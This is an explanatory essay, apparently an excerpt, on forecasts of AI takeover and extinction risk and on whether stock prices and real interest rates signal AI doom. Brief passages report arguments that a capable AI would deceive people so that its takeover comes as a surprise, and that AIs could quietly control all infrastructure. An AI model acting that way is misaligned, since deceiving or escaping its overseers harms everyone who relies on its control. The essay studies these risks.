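Samotsvety is a small forecasting group. Most of its members had very strong records on public forecasting sites, and a few are superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 38%. Its 11 members' estimates for takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and even the lowest was about eight times the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, which explains some of the gap between the two groups but is unlikely to explain all of it.

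The group had probably thought harder about AI than most tournament participants. Most members had at least read Joseph Carlsmith's report, and about five had some technical background. But some had joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. The five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining gave 14% for takeover and 23% for the conditional question. So background matters here too, although 14% is still very high by superforecasters' standards.

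*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) weighted each forecaster by performance on resolved questions, typically many hundreds of them, and arrived at a 3.39% chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100. That is near the AI experts' figure, and the method relies less on which group each forecaster belongs to. If we trust superforecasters because of their good short-run records, this estimate has a similar claim to trust.

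A difference in how forecasts were combined also weakens the best-known evidence that superforecasters beat experts. In comparisons with American intelligence analysts, the Good Judgment Project pooled its forecasters' probabilities with a statistical formula, while the analysts' figures came from an internal prediction market. Part of the superforecasters' advantage may therefore have come from the formula. In the tournament, taking a group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, much more than the 0.18 standard deviations separating the most and least accurate groups of participants.

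### Can anyone estimate this at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to argue over 0.38% versus 3%, because no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is reliable enough to guide policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, but nothing resembling AI extinction has happened. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a far wider spread than the gap between the two groups' medians.

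They also argue that a good track record cannot validate such judgements, which applies directly to superforecasters. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different sets of questions, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first one scoring better under a common scoring rule.

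That number is so large partly because luck affects the two forecasters' scores differently when they answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. About 1,000 of those would concern events with true chances below 1%, and about five of these events would happen, while the second forecaster would have expected ten. But nobody has a record of 100,000 forecasts either. A superforecaster's record can't show whether "0.38%" should have been 0.04% or 3%, even though it can show that "70%" means about 70%.

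Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the estimates are probably too high, partly because some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can know the right number. It also fits the tournament poorly, since superforecasters' first answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%, so some of them were willing to answer zero.

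Hickman (2024), of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on rare and distant events can still be useful for policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends expressing uncertainty in ways that don't reduce it to a single probability. The critique is a convincing warning against treating 0.38% as a measurement, but it doesn't support treating the risk as zero, since that is also an estimate.

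### What 0.38% would mean if it were right

A 0.38% chance of losing 8.2 billion people means about 31 million expected deaths, excluding anyone not yet born. Spread over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, that is about 400,000 a year. This estimate is as uncertain as the probability it uses. At the 1 in 30 million that the public gave when asked for odds, expected deaths would be about 270. But anyone who cites the superforecasters' figure as good news is also accepting an estimate of 31 million expected deaths.

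The forecasters did not treat their low numbers as a reason to ignore AI. One sceptic in the follow-up project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats.

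## Do market prices count against AI doom?

The tournament's organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, and an ordinary prediction market cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. Cowen looks at share prices instead, because investors could profit if shares crashed in the lead-up to a disaster. His argument seriously challenges people who think doom is both likely and close. It is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at a few percent over the century, since a risk that small would hardly move any price.

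### Why nobody can bet on extinction directly

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2100. Nobody will ever collect that dollar, so the only financial reason to buy the contract is to resell it at a higher price.

A bet against extinction does pay out, but only after 74 years. If the market price implies a 5% risk, the opposite contract costs 95 cents and returns a dollar in 2100, a gain of about 0.07% a year. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 5 cents for that dollar, even if certain that humanity would survive. An extinction contract could therefore stay overpriced for decades, because betting against it is such a poor investment. Manifold, where people bet play money, has hosted questions about AI wiping out humanity,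 but its prices are closer to an opinion poll.

There are ways around this, but none is very good. A sceptic can pay a worrier now, and the worrier can pay back double if everyone is still alive on an agreed date. But the worrier benefits only by spending the money before then, so the sceptic has to trust that someone who expects to die will still be able to repay the debt. People can also bet on events they would survive to see, such as AI causing a certain number of deaths. Those bets can pay out, but someone still has to judge what a thousand deaths, for example, would imply about the chance that AI kills everyone.

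Cowen has said little about AI questions on prediction markets. In his main post on shorting, he says only that many of the people worried about AI doom are fans of prediction markets in other contexts, which implies that they should pay attention to the stock market too. Stocks largely avoid the problem of collecting on a bet about extinction, because an investor who bets on a fall can collect as soon as other people become afraid.

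### The October 2024 argument

In the October 2024 Marginal Revolution post *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, Cowen wrote that effective altruists are unusually good at mastering other people's subjects, but that he had never met one who understood finance at a comparable level. When he asked people who feared AI whether they had thought about being short the market (holding a position that gains when share prices fall), he heard ten kinds of excuse. Nobody offered to study finance or planned to ask a future AI how to make the trade. He named one exception, the writer Aella, whom he believed to be "in essence short the market".

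Cowen argues in the post that people who expect disaster should see a short position as a hedge rather than a gamble, and that those who never consider one either haven't thought their view through or don't quite hold it. Separately, he writes that market prices "basically offer zero support" for predictions of doom, and that this is embarrassing whether or not the worriers should take short positions.

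People who worry about AI doom but don't bet on it could be hypocrites and still be right about the danger, and investors could be right to ignore the danger even if every worrier has hedged against it. But the charge of hypocrisy and the argument from market prices both assume that share prices would fall while there is still time to sell. If AI profits keep prices rising until a sudden end, a sincere worrier would expect high prices and gain nothing by shorting shares.

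Cowen defended this assumption the same month in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). At a conference in Berkeley, several people worried about AI had insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would deceive people. Cowen replied that if markets won't fall even partly in advance, nothing that happens in the meantime will persuade more investors of the danger. He asked why anyone should hold a view so firmly now if it won't gain new supporters after 20 more years of evidence and argument.

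Asking why they haven't sold their shares is a good challenge to people who claim to be nearly certain of AI doom, but an investor can be persuaded of the risk and still not sell. Suppose a share will be worth $100 next year if humanity survives, and there is a 10% chance that it won't. That risk doesn't make the share worth a tenth less compared with cash or bonds, because extinction would make those worthless too. The investor gains nothing by switching into them, and can benefit from the belief only by saving less and spending more now. Fear of sudden extinction could therefore become widespread without making shares look worse than other ways to save.

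### The replies Cowen rejects

Cowen left readers to work out what was wrong with the ten replies, and suggested that AI models could help them. Some are easy to answer. For example, people who say they don't know how to short the market can buy a put option, a contract that gives them the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. The option gains value when the asset's price falls far enough, and buyers can lose no more than what they paid for the option.

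The reply "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" ignores the time between a market crash and the end. Cowen suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years. A worrier might prefer to spend them on safety research, and money could be worth more than usual then because governments would be frightened enough to listen. Another reply was that things will be really great if the world doesn't end. That is a reason to own shares, but people who expect a good outcome can still hedge against a bad one, as homeowners do when they buy insurance.

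Not knowing the date is a harder problem, because puts expire and the buyer has to keep paying for new ones. In an addendum, Cowen told worriers to "just keep on buying puts" with a small percentage of their wealth. Whether that is sensible depends on the odds, and for some worriers it is very expensive.

The question "Did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?" challenges Cowen's claim that calm prices are evidence of safety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few traders saw trouble coming and made fortunes, but they didn't control enough money to push prices down early. In early 2020, some people took the coronavirus seriously before most investors did, bought puts and made large profits. These cases support Cowen's point about sincerity, since they show that people who worry early can profit when the market is slow to react. But that slowness also weakens his claim about calm prices.

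### The exchange of August 2026

Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, when the science journalist Tom Chivers objected that Cowen was missing the point. Chivers's median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, which made shorting a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller but real chance that AI would kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen answered that Chivers could do both by keeping most of his money in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a very large fall. Many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would include points of "great worry and catastrophe" at which he could cash in well before everyone died. If the fear proved wrong, he could regard the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. Cowen suspected that worriers don't buy the puts because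 they sense, deep down, that AI won't be that bad.

Some people had told Cowen that markets are bad at pricing long-term risks of this kind. He replied that this was all the more reason to buy puts, since they would be too cheap. His reply defends his claim about sincerity by giving up his claim about prices, because if investors misprice the danger, their calm is no evidence that it is small.

A Twitter user then objected that by the time any humans started worrying about a takeover, AIs would already control all infrastructure. Cowen replied in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* that the objector was already worrying about one. He found it absurd to expect problems such as cyberattacks to multiply in public without anyone else, including investors, noticing. He added that even if the end came suddenly, people who had bought puts with their savings would not have lowered their standard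 of living before they died.

Cowen is right that the objector overstated the case, but a theory can predict a sudden failure without predicting warnings. An engineer may think a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing without expecting it to sag first. The point about savings also answers only part of the objection, because the cost of the puts falls mainly on people who survive and retire with less.

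According to Cowen, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, repeated objections from the blog's comments section. Cowen first addressed the objection that it's unclear which shares to short. He replied that if this is a big problem, the risk can't be very systemic. He added that people who expect calamities within ten years, and see the evidence piling up, should buy puts even if they are unsure of the timing, and that they don't need ten-year contracts. A put on a whole share index removes the need to pick companies. But if AI companies make up much of the index, the index could keep rising while most other businesses, and most people, did badly.

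Investors had become alarmed about AI earlier that year, after Citrini Research published a blog post in February 2026 imagining that by 2028 AI had pushed unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis. According to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), the post briefly unsettled Wall Street and software shares fell. This supports Cowen's belief that fear of AI can affect prices before any disaster happens. Yet Cowen dismissed the scenario as "incorrect right off the bat". If investors sell in response to an argument he considers bad, their failure to sell in response to a different argument is weaker evidence against it.

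### What would the puts have to pay?

Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 10% chance of an AI-driven crash in the next 16 years, spread evenly over those years, or about 0.6% a year. If they buy one-year puts each year, the puts must pay about 160 times their annual cost in a crash for the buyer to break even on average. At $10,000 a year, the buyer spends up to $160,000 for a one in ten chance of $1.6 million.

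That would be a large payoff for a put. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put that lets the holder sell at 70 costs 1. If the index falls to 40, the put pays 30 times its cost. The most it can pay is 70 times its cost, if the index falls to zero. Puts with a lower selling price cost less and can pay higher multiples, but only after a deeper fall.

The table gives the break-even payoff for several beliefs. The last column is for a cautious buyer who values an extra dollar in the crash at four ordinary dollars. One common formula for risk aversion gives that value for someone who has just lost half their wealth.

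| Belief about an AI disaster | Break-even payoff | Break-even payoff, cautious buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 16 years, always with a crash first | 160 times cost | 40 times |
| 10% over 16 years, half without warning | 320 times | 80 times |
| 10% over 3 years, always with a crash first | 30 times | 7.5 times |
| 10% over 3 years, half without warning | 60 times | 15 times |
| 50% over 10 years, half without warning | 40 times | 10 times |

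If puts would pay 30 times their cost in a crash, the person with a 10% fear spread over 16 years should probably not buy them, even if cautious. The cautious people in the last three rows should buy them. Puts also pay in ordinary crashes, so they are somewhat better value than the table suggests. If those crashes returned half the money spent on puts over time, the figures in the middle column would halve.

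Investors could instead hold funds that gain when markets become turbulent, but doing so for years is costly too. One such fund, which invests in medium-term volatility contracts, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Its jump at the start of the pandemic only brought it back to where it had been about three and a half years earlier.

Cowen's advice suits people who expect disaster soon, and he did say that advocates "with relatively extreme views" should be spreading it. It is poor advice for someone like Chivers, who mainly expects a boom, unless the feared disaster is close and likely to start with a crash. Where the advice is poor, declining to buy is not a sign of bad faith.

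### The case for owning AI shares

Many people who worry about AI doom have bet on AI's success. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) answered Cowen's challenge by saying that the investment advice he received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares. Some recommended call options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises very fast. Yglesias explains that they expect AI to become transformative and see some chance that it then kills everyone, and that the first belief matters far more to an investor. On this account, the opposite view in financial terms is that AI is a bubble.

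Cowen calls long positions easy bets, because people who buy shares for bad reasons still earn normal returns on average. That is true of a broad share fund but much less true of call options, which expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. Buying calls is therefore as real a test of belief as buying puts, but the belief is only that AI will be powerful. Yglesias himself thinks it "a little embarrassing" for the safety camp that its view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

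A portfolio model supports a similar conclusion about shares. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides money between a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky non-AI share. The best mix doesn't depend on how much the investor cares about the future compared with the present, so expecting to die soon is a reason to spend more but not to hold fewer shares. In the simplest version of such a model, someone who would normally spend 2% of their wealth each year should spend about 5% if they see a 3% annual chance of extinction.

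The model assumes, however, that average returns and risks stay constant. Cowen's worrier expects a crash that other investors haven't noticed, which would lower the average return on shares and make insurance more attractive. The model shows that extinction alone doesn't justify a short position, but it doesn't settle whether a crash beforehand would.

### Do interest rates give a better signal?

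In early 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if people respond to approaching doom by saving less, the effect should appear in real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. They consider share prices a poor guide. A high price for Alphabet could reflect hopes of safe AI but could not measure the risk of unsafe AI, and even safe AI might lower share prices by raising interest rates.

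They start from a standard formula in economics:

real interest rate = time discounting + (preference for smooth consumption × growth rate)

Time discounting includes the chance that people will die before they can spend their savings. People who expect to die soon, or to be far richer soon, have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people lend, and interest rates rise. With discounting of 1% a year and a smoothing preference of 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from AI implies 31%.

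Actual rates were far below that. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a similar argument from low rates and ordinary asset prices. It also predicted, in an appendix, that if investors came to expect transformative AI, shares in AI companies would rise and shares in businesses that AI could replace would fall.

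Prices have since moved some way in that direction. The 30-year real rate was around 2.5% for much of 2025. Nvidia's share price rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and late 2025, and software companies' shares had already fallen sharply before the Citrini scare. Heavy government borrowing and the end of very cheap money could explain the rise in rates without AI. But Nvidia's gains suggest that investors in 2022 had badly underestimated AI, which is a reason to be careful about treating their calm at the time as a forecast.

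There is also less evidence that real interest rates respond to doom than that they respond to growth. Chow and his co-authors found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, but they found almost no research on rates and extinction risk. They relied instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and invest more in education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. The nuclear war studies are relevant to Cowen's doubts about sincerity because they suggest that people who really fear catastrophe may change how much they save without ever shorting the market.

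Disasters that people expect to survive probably lower interest rates rather than raise them, because frightened people save more. This makes the interest-rate argument hard to combine with Cowen's. He expects visible trouble before any extinction, and if people expected to live through that trouble, rates might fall just as the danger was growing. Cowen has also joked, in what he calls his Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong", and the three economists admit to breaking this law throughout their paper.

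Even a trader who foresees extinction has little reason to correct bond prices, because the trade is profitable only if many other investors become convinced while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise, the trader either dies before profiting or looks foolish and may be fired. Pension funds own many long-term bonds because they have pensions to pay, and their managers can hardly stop planning for 2050 because they expect extinction. Individuals could borrow heavily and spend the money, but few banks would make a large unsecured loan and wait 15 years for repayment. Markets could therefore plausibly react late to an unprecedented danger.

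How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. Under the same formula, all else equal, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would raise a 3% real rate to nearly 10%. If many investors believed that, it would be hard to miss in interest rates, so ordinary rates are decent evidence that few do. A 10% chance over 16 years would raise the rate to only about 3.7%. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance by 2100, which would add about 0.04 percentage points, and bond yields often move by that much in a day.
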